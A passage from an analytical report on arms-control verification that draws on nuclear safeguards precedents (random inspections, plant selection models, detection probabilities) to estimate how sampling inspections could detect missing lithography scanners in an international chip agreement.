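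The measured saving was much smaller than one might expect from the plan for the plutonium fuel plant. Japan's national inspectors, who accompany the IAEA's, cut their PDI at the site by about 30%. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might save a similar share, but reported no figure for it. The planned and measured savings aren't directly comparable, because the site includes the reprocessing plant, where inspectors remained resident. Random visits also required two national inspectors to stand by in case the IAEA called an inspection, and PDI may not include that time.

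Kikuchi and colleagues, from the Japanese organisations running the system, still favoured it. But they concluded that random inspections without advanced monitoring and greater transparency would have difficulty meeting either the deadline or the required detection probability at a large plutonium plant. They also cited the IAEA's 2002 guidelines, which do not list reducing checks on declared material as a purpose of unannounced and short-notice inspections. How to reach a given detection probability for the material inside each sector remained an open question.

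The conversion plant later switched from random to scheduled inspections when it resumed production. Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues (2016) explain in *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme* that planners had designed the random inspections for periods between production campaigns. In 2014 the plant had to restart to turn leftover plutonium solution into safer powder, so the operator, the Japanese government and the IAEA agreed on scheduled visits, called "fixed-day RII". Remote monitoring, near-real-time accountancy and more timely declarations were meant to compensate for the lost unpredictability. Ishiyama and colleagues, who also worked for the operator, say the change required no additional PDI and did not reduce the detection probability, although it gave plant staff more work. Fabs normally run around the clock, so scanner inspections would conflict with production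 on every visit.

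## Can an inspectorate leave some plants unvisited in a given year?

At Tokai, inspectors chose at random among the sectors of a single site. An inspectorate could also choose at random among whole plants, so that some go a year or more without a visit. Choosing among whole plants is the closest nuclear precedent for inspecting hundreds of fabs. It can raise the chance of detection when every visit has a high fixed cost, but it has met more resistance than random dates, mainly because the IAEA is supposed to reach a conclusion about every plant.

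### Why similar plants got similar inspections

The IAEA traditionally designed one inspection approach for each type of facility and planned the same effort at all comparable facilities. In *L'application de garanties au cycle du combustible* (1984), Hans Gruemm, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described this as a transparent way to avoid discriminating between states. If two states run the same kind of reactor and inspectors visit only one, that state can reasonably ask why. Paragraph 90(b) of the 1972 model agreement also supports this practice, because it requires a conclusion for each material balance area, which is a plant or part of a plant with its own accounts.

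Equal treatment still allowed the IAEA to put more effort into some facilities than others. In 1983 it devoted about 35% of its inspection effort to 14 sensitive facilities, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the rest to more than 400 others. Its staff could carry out only about half of the routine inspection effort planned for that year, so Gruemm looked for ways to reduce the effort needed.

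One option was to choose at random which of a state's similar reactors to inspect. Seven states had more than five nuclear power plants of one type, and these accounted for about 19% of the planned effort. Gruemm assumed, arbitrarily, that random selection would halve the effort there. Because the IAEA was delivering only half of its plan, the real saving would be about 5% of the total. He thought this was small compared with the effectiveness that might be lost. He also doubted that the visits would surprise anyone, since visas and arrangements for national escorts would alert a state. A thorough inspection also needs preparation, because the operator has to update its records and inspectors can see a power reactor's core only when its lid is off.

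Petit made a stronger case for random selection a few years later. According to Sanborn and Lu, he expected the number of plants to grow faster than the IAEA's resources, so that each inspector-day would have to cover twice as much material. He saw no hope of doing this with uniform routine inspections at all similar plants. He also considered it impractical to inspect many plants simultaneously, and proposed choosing the activities at individual plants essentially at random.

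Gruemm's 5% and Petit's doubling do not directly contradict each other, because Gruemm estimated what random selection would save among the reactors of 1984, while Petit described how much the IAEA would eventually need to save. Random selection saves more as the number of similar plants in a group grows, so it matters more for fabs than it did for Gruemm's reactors.

### What the consultants accepted

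The IAEA asked outside consultants about this twice. The consultants who met in 1984 supported further tests of random selection, both of facilities and of inspection activities, and more work on the zone approach that Canada was testing. They did not recommend further study of looser criteria for states whose fuel cycles seemed less dangerous.

A second meeting reviewed progress in 1991. Its working group on zones was clearly positive, especially about natural and low enriched uranium. The group on randomization accepted the technical basis but was more hesitant, partly because most of its questions concerned choosing facilities at random rather than subtler uses of randomization. It raised practical problems with keeping the plan confidential and with inspectors' morale, and asked how the IAEA should report on a plant that had not been selected.

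Inspection plans are harder to keep secret across many plants than at one. *Future Issues in International Safeguards* (Hakkila, Markin and Mullen, 1991) discusses plants that lie close together, which inspectors usually visit on a single tour to save travel. If inspectors randomly select whole clusters and visit every plant in them, an operator who sees that they have skipped a neighbouring plant knows that they won't visit his either. If they visit every cluster and randomly select plants within each, operators remain uncertain, but inspectors make long trips for only a few inspections.

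Morale might suffer because inspectors would have less control over when and where they travelled. Staff would also have to wait on call, as Japan's national inspectors later did at Tokai.

A skipped visit could also interrupt the camera record. In 1991 the IAEA's cameras could run unattended for only three months. Hakkila and colleagues suggested adding storage and using cameras that recorded only when something moved. Remote monitoring of the kind Japan later used would also help.

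### What to report about a plant that nobody visited

Hakkila and colleagues answer the reporting problem by comparing plants with containers. Inspectors who check a sample of containers and find nothing wrong accept the whole stratum. By the same reasoning, they could accept a whole group of plants after inspecting a random selection of them.

The conditions for sampling within one plant then apply to every plant in the group. Operators must commit to their records beforehand and must not have time to restore falsified items. Each item in the group must also have the same chance of being checked, or a chance proportional to the material it holds. If inspectors visit each plant with probability PF and check a fraction PS of its items, each item's chance of being checked is PF × PS. Inspectors can keep this chance equal across the group by using the same PF and PS at every plant.

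The IAEA could publish a calendar of possible inspections and keep secret only which of them will take place. Hakkila and colleagues think this is necessary for full inventories at plants handling loose material, because the operator has to prepare for an inventory. Completely unannounced interim visits might work at power reactors, where there is less to prepare.

The comparison with containers is statistically sound, but it supports a conclusion only about the plants as a group. Suppose inspectors visit 15 of 30 plants and always recognize a violation. If three plants are in violation, inspectors have an 89% chance of visiting at least one of them, but if only one is, the chance is 50%. Finding no violations is therefore good evidence against widespread cheating but weak evidence about any particular plant. An honest report would give the number of plants visited and the probability of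 detection for the group. That may be statistically adequate, but it does not clearly satisfy paragraph 90(b). A new agreement on scanners could avoid the conflict by requiring conclusions about each state's fleet instead of each plant.

### When drawing lots finds more

In 1988 Markin, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared several ways of randomizing inspection effort. Sanborn and Lu report his finding that inspectors can raise the detection probability for a fixed total effort by choosing at random which facilities to verify. Visiting every facility and dividing the effort among them at random does not help, because each visit requires a fixed amount of overhead that inspectors save only by skipping the facility.

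Suppose there are ten stores like the one in the earlier examples, each with 200 fuel assemblies, and someone empties five assemblies in one of them. Inspectors have a budget equivalent to 300 checks. The table compares the chance of detection when each visit has an overhead equivalent to 20 checks and when visits have no overhead, assuming that inspectors recognize every emptied assembly they check.

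| Stores visited, drawn at random | Checks per store, with overhead | Chance of detection | Checks per store, without overhead | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23% | 30 | 56% |
| 5 | 40 | 34% | 60 | 42% |
| 3 | 80 | 28% | 100 | 29% |

When each visit has overhead, visiting five stores is better than visiting all ten. Visiting only three is worse than visiting five, because inspectors are likely to miss the right store. If inspectors instead went to all ten stores but made 20 checks in each of five and none in the others, they would have about a 21% chance of detection. They would have spent the overhead of ten visits and gained nothing from choosing stores at random.

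If visits had no overhead, inspectors should visit every plant. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, give the general rule for two inspected parties. Inspectors should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each additional hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and divide their time between both if it adds less. Overhead favours choosing one at random because the first hours of a visit detect nothing.

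Spreading inspection time across all plants is equivalent to concentrating it on a few drawn by lot when the chance of detection rises in direct proportion to effort. Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger (2022), in *Effort Bounded Inspections*, give the example of an inspector with one hour for three facilities, who could spend 20 minutes in each or the full hour in one drawn by lot. Both versions of their game have the same solution in the proportional case, which applies when a violation involves only one item, such as a single spent fuel cask or a single scanner. Drawing lots then helps only by saving overhead.

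Markin also found that raising the chance of detection could conflict with the IAEA's inspection criteria. If the criteria require inspectors to verify every store, the plan with a 34% chance of detection fails them at five stores, while the plan with a 23% chance may meet them at all ten.

### An owner who knows the odds

*Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* (Canty, Stein and Avenhaus, 1987) models the choice among plants as a game in which inspectors try to maximize the detection probability and the violator tries to minimize it. The model's inputs are the effort required to verify each plant, the chance of detecting a diversion there if inspectors visit, and the total effort available.

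A simplified version shows how a violator should use the selection odds. The risk at a plant is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that inspectors who come will detect the violation. A violator who knows both numbers picks the plant where the product is smallest, so inspectors do best if they make it the same everywhere. Let plant i take e_i days to inspect, with a chance p_i of detection during a visit, and call the common risk v. The chance of visiting plant i must then be v/p_i, which costs v × e_i/p_i days on average. Setting the total equal to the available effort E gives:

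v = E / Σ(e_i/p_i)

This holds as long as no plant needs a chance of a visit above 100%.

Suppose a state has two large plants and eight small ones. A large plant takes 20 days to inspect, and a visit has a 50% chance of detecting a violation there. A small plant takes 5 days, and a visit always detects a violation. Inspectors have 30 days. If every plant has the same chance of a visit, that chance is 37.5%, and the violator chooses a large plant, where the chance of detection is about 19%. If inspectors instead randomly pick one large plant and two small ones, which also takes 30 days, the chance of detection is 25% at every plant.

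The violator's best response is then to pick a plant at random, with probability proportional to e_i/p_i, which gives each large plant a one in three chance of being used and each small plant one in 24. The most attractive plants are those that take the most resources to inspect or where inspectors often miss violations. The violator should also keep the whole violation in one plant. In the example with ten stores and five visits, taking one assembly from each of five stores would raise the risk of detection from 34% to about 42%.

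Unequal inspection odds are hard to reconcile with equal treatment, even though they give a violator the same risk everywhere. Canty and colleagues argued against a minimum detection probability for every state regardless of its fuel cycle. In *The Reduced Frequency Unannounced Verification Model* (Canty, Avenhaus and Stein, 1988), they added measurement errors and false alarms and still concluded that random selection of plants could save inspection effort and reduce intrusion.

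Sanborn and Lu were more reserved about the 1987 model, whose example they considered a radical departure from IAEA practice. They pointed out that the model has no time dimension and doesn't let inspectors vary the effort at a plant to change the chance of detection. The lack of a time dimension matters because violators learn during the year. If inspectors draw one of two large plants and the owner of both sees them arrive, the owner knows they won't visit the other until the next draw. Leaving visited plants in the draw would avoid this, for the same reason that inspectors should not fix the number of visits to a single plant.

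None of the five field trials that Sanborn and Lu reviewed involved choosing plants at random. The case for random selection therefore rests on models alone, whereas both models and practical tests support short-notice visits.

### How far practice has moved

Equal treatment has a different meaning today. Under integrated safeguards, which date from the early 2000s, the IAEA designs an approach for each state. The IAEA (2014) described non-discrimination as using uniform processes for all states with the same type of agreement, while still concentrating effort on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. Two similar plants in different states can therefore receive different amounts of inspection, as long as the IAEA used the same procedure to decide.

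A mature inspection system can leave most of its minor sites unvisited in a given year, as Japan's did for nuclear facilities in 2024. According to the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority, national inspectors visited all six fuel fabrication plants, all three reprocessing facilities and 54 of 57 power reactors that year, but only 15 of 22 research reactors and 43 of 200 facilities in a category of "various users", which includes research and development sites. The reprocessing facilities alone took 724 of the 1,912 person-days. These figures cover Japan's own inspections, not the IAEA's, and do not show whether inspectors chose the 43 by lot or another way.

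The IAEA regards one domestic inspection every three years as good practice for locations that hold small amounts of nuclear material, according to *Capacity Building Through Experiences of Domestic Inspections at LOFs*. This summary of Japanese inspectors' experience comes from APSN, a network of safeguards authorities in the Asia-Pacific region. The inspectors struggled at first and tried to meet the IAEA's expectation as far as possible.

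A fixed three-year rotation would visit every holder once per cycle, but each holder would know after a visit that the next one was years away. Giving every holder an independent one in three chance of a visit each year would remove that certainty. About 30% of holders would then go unvisited in any three-year period, and about 9% in any six-year period. Inspectors could keep the annual draw and also visit any holder that had not been visited for, say, five years.

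### A calculation for North Korea

The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, calculated how many sites inspectors would need to visit to have a 90% chance of finding at least one North Korean violation of a denuclearization deal. It treated each site as a single item in a sample and assumed that inspectors at a site with a violation would recognize it 91% of the time.

If five of the roughly 400 buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex were in violation, inspectors would need to visit 164 buildings. If ten of 14,000 underground facilities were in violation, inspectors would need to visit about 3,206. The formula from the earlier sections, adjusted for recognition, gives 163 and 3,165. The total for the underground facilities is about as large as the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide in a year.

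These totals depend heavily on the assumed number of sites in violation, which the institute says must come from intelligence and educated guesses. If North Korea hid its weapons in two underground facilities instead of ten, the same formula would require visits to about 10,520 of the 14,000. The institute considers this unlikely, since North Korea could then lose much of its arsenal in a single discovery. It also assumes that every site is equally likely to be in violation, because good intelligence on North Korea is scarce. With better information, inspectors could assign suspicious sites higher odds of violation. The 91% recognition rate may be optimistic for a tunnel complex, where inspectors could visit the right site and still miss the room where the weapons are.

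## How likely would sampling be to find missing scanners in a fleet of thousands?

The number of scanners inspectors would have to check depends heavily on how many are missing. If ten were missing from the reference fleet of 4,000, inspectors would have to check about 820 machines for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty bay or dummy. If only one were missing, they would have to check 3,600. Similarly, in the Asan Institute's calculation for North Korea, cutting the assumed number of sites in violation from ten to two more than tripled the visits inspectors would need.

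The detection probabilities below are this report's own calculations. They apply the IAEA's sample-size formula to an assumed fleet of 4,000 scanners, all treated as immersion machines of equal value. Until the discussion of dummies, they also assume that inspectors recognise every false item they check.

### How many missing scanners would matter?

The IAEA gets its goal number by dividing a significant quantity by the contents of one item. Nobody has set a significant quantity for chips. A rough substitute is the number of advanced wafers that the missing scanners could help produce each month. That depends on how many exposures a scanner makes and how many each wafer needs.

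ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists a top speed of 295 wafers an hour for this immersion model, or about 7,100 a day running nonstop. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* reports that the latest machines have reached just over 6,000 a day at their best. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the theoretical ceiling for a similar machine at 2.4 million exposures a year, or about 6,600 a day. The estimates here assume 4,000 a day, or 120,000 in a 30-day month, because machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers.

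The number of exposures per wafer is harder to estimate. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, from 2016, reports ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip if the fab uses immersion machines and exposes the finest layers several times. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 steps for such a chip, probably because it includes the coarser layers, which older dry machines can print. The figure of 34 would then apply to an owner with plenty of dry machines, and 80 to one who has to print every layer on the missing scanners.

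| Missing scanners | Wafers a month at 80 exposures each | Wafers a month at 34 exposures each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 17,600 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 35,300 |
| 50 | 75,000 | 176,000 |

Two published estimates imply monthly wafer output per machine of the same order of magnitude. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* estimated in early 2023 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make well over 100,000 7-nanometre wafers a month with its hundred or more DUV machines. That is roughly 1,000 per machine, counting dry machines as well as immersion ones. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 immersion machines could sustain several million wafers. If that means three million a year, each machine would support about 2,800 a month.

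All these figures favour the owner, because they assume that only the scanners limit production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, each scanner also needs a matched coater track, the machine that applies and develops the light-sensitive coating. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. An owner hiding a scanner from inspectors would also have to hide it from ASML's engineers or do without them.

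To set a goal number, planners need some idea of how many wafers would be dangerous. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, has a target of 1.6 million logic dies (the chips that do the computing) for 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute. If 60 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20% of them work, the lowest yield the institute cites for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need about 11,000 wafers a month to meet its target. By the table's figures, four to eight missing scanners could print that many.

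An agreement meant to prevent a secret programme the size of Huawei's would therefore need a goal number of about four to eight, or lower if yields were better. Ten is a round number on the lenient side. Fifty would be very lenient, because 50 scanners could support roughly the 100,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC, which is more than Samsung and Intel's combined capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below in early 2023.

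### Sample sizes for the reference fleet

The table gives the number of scanners inspectors would have to check, calculated with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/r)) for N = 4,000.

| Missing scanners (r) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 175 | 518 | 1,477 |
| 10 | 89 | 268 | 823 |
| 50 | 18 | 56 | 181 |

For r = 10 and 90% detection, the formula gives 4,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 822.7. The exact hypergeometric formula gives 822, so the approximation is very close here.

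A sampling plan can still detect fewer missing scanners than its goal number, but with a lower probability. If inspectors check 823 scanners, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one missing when eight are missing, 60% when four are, and 21% when one is. An owner who knows that the goal is ten therefore gains little by stopping at nine, which would still carry an 87% risk of detection. Similarly, if inspectors choose ten as the goal when the dangerous number is really five, they would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five.

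Raising the target chance of detection from 20% to 90% takes about nine times as many checks but only about four times as much inspection effort. If inspectors drew scanners from the whole fleet, the 89 checks for a 20% chance would fall in about 73 fabs and take at least 73 PDI, since even a short visit counts as one PDI. At four checks per inspector per day, the 823 checks for a 90% chance would take about 280 PDI, spread over about 198 fabs. A full check of the fleet would take 1,000 PDI. If travel takes more effort than the work on site, the difference in effort between the two samples is smaller still, because the larger one needs fewer than three times as many trips.

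EUV scanners would need a separate stratum with a lower goal number. By ASML's 2016 count, a 7-nanometre chip takes nine steps with EUV alone and 34 with immersion. A current EUV scanner processes 230 wafers an hour and an immersion scanner 295. Together, these figures mean that one EUV scanner does the work of about three immersion scanners, so a goal of ten immersion scanners becomes four EUV scanners, rounded up. If there were 300 EUV scanners, inspectors would have to check 132 of them, or 44%, for a 90% chance of detecting that four were missing.

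That count predates the use of EUV in mass production, and a newer comparison gives EUV a smaller advantage. Tom's Hardware cites about 19 masks for the finest part of a 7-nanometre process without EUV, and about 10 with it. An EUV machine would then be worth only about one and a half immersion machines. The goal would rise to seven, and the sample would fall to 85. Either way, inspectors would check a larger share of the EUV machines than of the immersion machines.

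### Ten scanners from one fab, or one from each of ten

The formula assumes that every scanner is equally likely to be in the sample, whether or not its neighbours are. An inspectorate would be tempted to save travel by visiting a few fabs and checking every scanner in them, which would break that assumption.

Suppose a fleet has 4,000 scanners, 20 in each of 200 fabs, and inspectors can make 800 checks. They could check every scanner in 40 randomly chosen fabs, check four randomly chosen scanners in every fab, or draw 800 scanners at random from the whole list. Each scanner has a 20% chance of being checked under all three plans, but the chance of finding at least one missing scanner differs greatly between them when an owner takes several from the same fab.

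| Source of the ten missing scanners | 40 fabs in full | Four machines in every fab | Random draw of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one fab | 20% | 96% | 89% |
| Five from each of two fabs | 36% | 92% | 89% |
| Two from each of five fabs | 68% | 90% | 89% |
| One from each of ten fabs | 90% | 89% | 89% |

If all ten missing scanners come from one fab, inspectors who check every machine in 40 of the 200 fabs have a 20% chance of visiting that fab and finding all ten. Inspectors who check four machines in every fab are certain to visit it, and half of its 20 machines are missing. They would find none of the missing scanners only if all four machines they picked there were genuine, which has a probability of (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 4%.

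If the ten missing scanners come from ten different fabs, the four-machine plan has an independent 20% chance of detecting each one. The chance that it detects none of them is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Checking whole fabs does very slightly better in this case, because each visit to a fab with no missing scanners makes the next visit a little more likely to reach a fab that has one.

An owner who knows the sampling plan will choose the row that is worst for the inspectors. The chance of detection is then 20% if they check whole fabs and 89% under either of the other plans. The owner might well prefer to take all ten machines from one fab anyway, because that involves one plant's staff and one set of false records, while taking one machine from each of ten plants means trusting ten managers. But the owner would have trouble explaining the output of a fab missing half its scanners.

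The random draw saves hardly any travel compared with visiting every fab, because it misses a given fab only about 1% of the time and so would send inspectors to about 198 of the 200. They would check one machine at some fabs and nine at others, so at four checks a day the draw would take about 270 PDI, compared with 200 for the four-machine plan. Checking a fixed share of the machines in every fab is therefore the better choice if inspectors can visit every fab.

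Visiting 100 fabs and checking eight machines in each would take the same 200 PDI with half the trips. The chance of detection would still be about 89% if the ten missing scanners came from ten different fabs. It would fall to 50% if they all came from one, because under any plan the chance of detecting a removal from a single fab can't exceed the share of fabs that inspectors visit.

Checking whole fabs would still probably miss scanners taken from a single fab, even after counting travel time. If each visit took two extra person-days for travel and cleanroom access, checking four machines in each of 200 fabs would take 600 person-days. In the same number of person-days, inspectors could check every machine in 85 fabs. Their chance of discovering that scanners were missing would rise to more than 99% if the scanners came from ten fabs, but only to about 43% if they all came from one.

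Checking whole fabs works better when only one scanner is missing. With the same budget, checking every machine at 85 fabs gives a 43% chance of finding it, compared with 20% for checking four machines at every fab. Skipping fabs helps in this case because it saves overhead, the effect Markin described for nuclear facilities. Inspecting whole fabs might be reasonable if the main concern is single EUV machines, but it would be the wrong choice if the main concern is groups of ten immersion machines.

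Real fabs differ in size, and the rule of four machines per fab would work less well in large ones. In a fab with 60 scanners, a sample of four would have only about a 53% chance of including at least one of ten missing machines. Checking one machine in five, or 12 of the 60, would raise that to 91%. The inspectorate should therefore check a fixed fraction of each fab's scanners rather than a fixed number.

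### Several years of draws

If scanners stay missing, each year's random sample gives inspectors another chance to find that out. If ten are missing and each sample has a 20% chance of including at least one of them, the chance of detection over five independent annual samples would be 67%. If each sample had a 50% chance, the chance of detection would be 75% after two years and 97% after five.

Spreading the checks over several years does not reduce the total number needed. The 20% plan uses 89 checks a year, or 445 over five years. Checking 445 scanners in a single draw would give a 69% chance of finding at least one of the ten immediately. However, yearly draws test the declaration regularly, cost less in any single year, and can catch removals that happen after the first draw.

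The owner can keep using the missing scanners until inspectors find one. If ten scanners disappear just after a draw, the 20% plan takes five years on average to find one of them. At the rates estimated above, the ten scanners could support between 0.9 million and 2.1 million wafers in that time. The 90% plan takes a little over a year on average, which reduces the output to about 200,000 to 470,000 wafers. An agreement might reasonably set its target according to how many wafers could be made before detection, because being found out may not matter to a programme that has already made the chips it needs.

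Owners could also remove scanners gradually, say two a year for five years. The chance of detection by the fifth draw would then be 49%, compared with 67% if all ten were removed at the start, but the owner would have had 30 scanner-years of use instead of 50. Each scanner-year of absence carries the same risk, roughly the fraction of the fleet that inspectors check in a year, so removing scanners slowly lowers the risk only by reducing output. Under the plan with 89 checks a year, an owner can expect about 45 to 50 scanner-years of use before detection, whether one scanner is missing or ten.

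If inspectors checked a different 800 machines each year, they would be certain to reach any permanent dummy within five years. Under this fixed rotation, though, an owner could take ten machines that inspectors had just checked and have almost five years before anyone looked again. If inspectors instead drew a new random sample of 800 from the whole fleet each year, the owner would face an 89% chance of detection at the next draw.

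### When some dummies pass

If inspectors recognise only half of the dummies they pick, the 90% chance from 823 checks falls to about 66%:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 823/4,000)^10 ≈ 0.66

Restoring the 90% would take 1,646 checks, exactly double. The five-year chance under the 20% plan would fall from 67% to about 43%.

This calculation assumes that each dummy's chance of passing a check is independent of the others, which overstates the chance of detection. An owner would probably build all ten dummies with the same forged nameplates and false vendor records. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this method defeats the check. Then either every dummy passes or every dummy fails, so the chance of detection from 823 checks is half of 90%, or 45%. More checks of the same kind, even over more years, could not raise it above 50%.

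In that case, a second kind of check, a test exposure, would help more. If inspectors requested one on 268 of the 823 machines, chosen at random, and no dummy could pass it, they would have a 50% chance of detection even if the forgery defeated the quick check. Averaged over the cases where the forgery does and does not defeat the quick check, the chance of detection would rise from 45% to 70%. The tests would interrupt production 268 times a year, which fabs would resist. Drawing the 268 machines from all 200 fabs would limit most fabs to one or two tests.

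### A smaller or larger fleet

Nobody has published a count of the world's scanners, so the estimate of 4,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If inspectors aim to detect the removal of ten scanners, the sample they need grows in proportion to the fleet. The last column of the table gives the sample needed to detect the removal of 1% of the fleet instead.

| Fleet | Checks for 90%, ten missing | Chance with 823 checks, ten missing | Checks for 90%, 1% missing |
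|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 412 | over 99% | 218 |
| 4,000 | 823 | 90% | 224 |
| 8,000 | 1,646 | 66% | 227 |

If the goal is set at 1% of the fleet, the required sample hardly changes as the fleet grows, as with an opinion poll. But 1% of the reference fleet is 40 scanners, which by the earlier estimate could support 60,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, several times what Huawei's 2026 target would require. The danger of a hidden stock depends on how much it can print, not on its share of the world total, so a fixed goal number is safer, even though it makes inspections more expensive as the fleet grows.

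Growth has been modest so far. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The company expects to ship a similar number in 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. Suppose a sampling plan has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing scanner when ten are missing. If no old machines retired, adding 130 machines a year would require about 27 more checks each year, and adding 170 would require about 35 more.

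These sales also suggest that a fleet of immersion machines alone is closer to the first row of the table than to the second, since ASML would need more than fifteen years to ship 2,000 at 130 a year. If an agreement left out the older dry machines, 412 checks might be enough. But inspectors would then have no check on those dry machines, which can take over the coarser layers, and the low end of the output range (1,500 wafers a month for each missing scanner) would become less realistic.

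### Separate draws for each country

An international inspectorate would probably have to draw a separate sample for each country, because governments would want conclusions about each other and not only about the world. This need not require more inspections. If the same fraction of scanners is sampled in every country, the chance of finding a missing one does not depend on how the missing scanners are divided between countries. The IAEA's 1982 manual shows the same for strata within a plant.

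Suppose ten countries have 400 scanners each. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten missing scanners, the formula gives 83 checks in each country, or 830 in all, compared with 823 for a single worldwide draw. The seven extra checks come from rounding up. If two countries colluded and each hid five scanners, inspectors would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one in each country, and a 90% chance of finding at least one across the two.

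The report on either country alone would be weaker, with a 68% chance of detecting five missing scanners when a rival government might demand 90%. If one country held 1,600 of the 4,000 scanners and the others insisted on a 90% chance of detecting five missing there, the sample in that country would rise from 330 to 591. If the goal elsewhere were to detect ten missing scanners, the worldwide sample would be about 1,085.

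Giving every country the same number of checks would be a mistake, even if it might look fair in a negotiation. If one country had 1,600 scanners, nine others had about 267 each, and inspectors checked 82 in each country, they would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of ten missing scanners in a smaller country but only about a 41% chance in the largest. Removals would be hardest to detect in the country with the largest fleet, whose chip industry could also most easily put the scanners to use.

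A goal of detecting ten missing scanners has no meaning for a country that, on its own, has only eight, but the formula would still give it two checks. Those checks have some value as part of the worldwide sample, but they would find a single missing scanner only a quarter of the time. Countries with small fleets could reasonably agree to have all their machines checked, which would take a few PDI and avoid the problem.

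Estimates for China show how uncertain a national calculation would be. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's immersion fleet at several hundred machines and estimates that the country acquired close to 90 in 2024. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The figures may differ because many of the machines arrived before 2021, or because the sources count differently. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten missing scanners, inspectors would need 38 checks in a fleet of 180 and 83 in a fleet of 400.

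Both samples are small, and one inspector could complete either within a month if the fabs were close together. The size of the national fleet therefore has little effect on the inspectors' workload. It matters much more for the completeness of the list, because inspectors can sample only the machines a state has declared.

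## What would short-notice visits to chip plants catch?

Short notice helps only if the owner could use a longer warning to hide something. It adds little to detecting a removed scanner, because nobody can put one back in a few hours. It matters more for detecting undeclared production, because staff can clear away wafers faster than inspectors can reach the cleanroom. But the number of visits and the quality of the fab's records matter even more for detecting undeclared production.

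### Notice time and moving time

In March 2022 Intel moved an EUV scanner from its development fab in Oregon to Fab 34, a new plant at Leixlip in Ireland. According to Engineers Ireland, a professional body, four Boeing 747 cargo planes and more than 35 trucks carried it there in pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes. The scanner has 100,000 parts and about 700 connections for electricity, gases and chemicals, and it occupies four levels of the building. Preparing the building took 18 months of design and construction, and more than 100 ASML staff helped assemble the scanner. Intel (2022) announced in late December, nine months after the scanner arrived, that it had produced its first EUV light, but it had not yet printed any wafers.

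Nine months is probably longer than an experienced owner would need. Fab 34 was new, and no other European plant had run a scanner of this kind in high-volume production. ASML sells relocation as a standard service, with its own engineers, tooling and procedures. Immersion machines are also simpler to install than EUV machines, and Nikon's *The NSR-S635E immersion scanner realizes ultra-high precision and productivity* advertises a modular design that greatly shortens installation. But scanners must also be calibrated after assembly, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reported that this would take "weeks if not months" for Intel's newest type of EUV machine.

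Even on the optimistic assumption that a skilled team could dismantle, ship, reinstall and calibrate a scanner in three weeks, the job would take three times as long as the week's notice that the IAEA normally gives a plant making low enriched fuel. A scanner that has left the fab will therefore still be missing when inspectors arrive, whether they give two hours' notice or a week's.

A week's notice could still let staff bring in a dummy from a nearby warehouse or refit a scanner that they had stripped for parts. ASML delivers more than 99% of requested parts within 24 hours, so an owner might replace a small module in time, although a projection lens would probably take much longer to fit and align. Two hours' notice would prevent most of this, but it would not catch an owner who keeps a convincing dummy in the bay all year.

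Short residence times weakened the trials at fuel plants but are not a problem for scanners. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article on ASML's website, says that about 95% of the lithography systems the company sold in the previous 30 years were still in use. A typical scanner is therefore available for checking on any date inspectors might choose, for many years. Powers also reports that more than 5,000 of the systems were working at the end of 2022, which confirms that a fleet including every type of scanner is larger than the reference fleet of 4,000.

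Moving a scanner is slow, which also gives inspectors time to detect a theft. If a stolen EUV scanner needed nine months to start printing elsewhere, a check every six months would reveal the theft before the scanner had exposed a wafer there. For 300 EUV scanners, this would require 600 checks a year, or about 150 PDI at four checks a day. But if the owner had a bay ready and needed only three weeks, inspectors would have to check every three weeks to be sure of finding the theft in time.

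Sensors could detect a lithography scanner being moved more cheaply than inspectors could. Avellar and Grunewald describe the laser curtain, a system from nuclear verification in which cameras and laser scanners monitor a virtual boundary around guarded items. It would suit lithography scanners because there is rarely a legitimate reason to move them. But service engineers would set it off, so the owner would have to log each maintenance visit and inspectors would have to match the alarms to the log.

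### Showing one machine at two fabs

Suppose an owner has declared one scanner at fab A and another at fab B, but has secretly sold the second. To hide the sale by borrowing, the owner would show inspectors the machine at A, move it to B, change its nameplate and show it again. If inspectors announced visits to A in January and B in November, the owner would have ten months to move the machine, which is enough even at the pace of Intel's move to Ireland.

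One defence is to inspect both fabs at nearly the same time, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Scanners move so slowly that inspecting both within three weeks could be close enough. Under the earlier plan, inspectors check four machines in each of the 200 fabs. An inspector who visited a fab every second working day would complete seven or eight visits in three weeks, so about 27 inspectors could cover the whole reference fleet, and two could cover a country with ten fabs.

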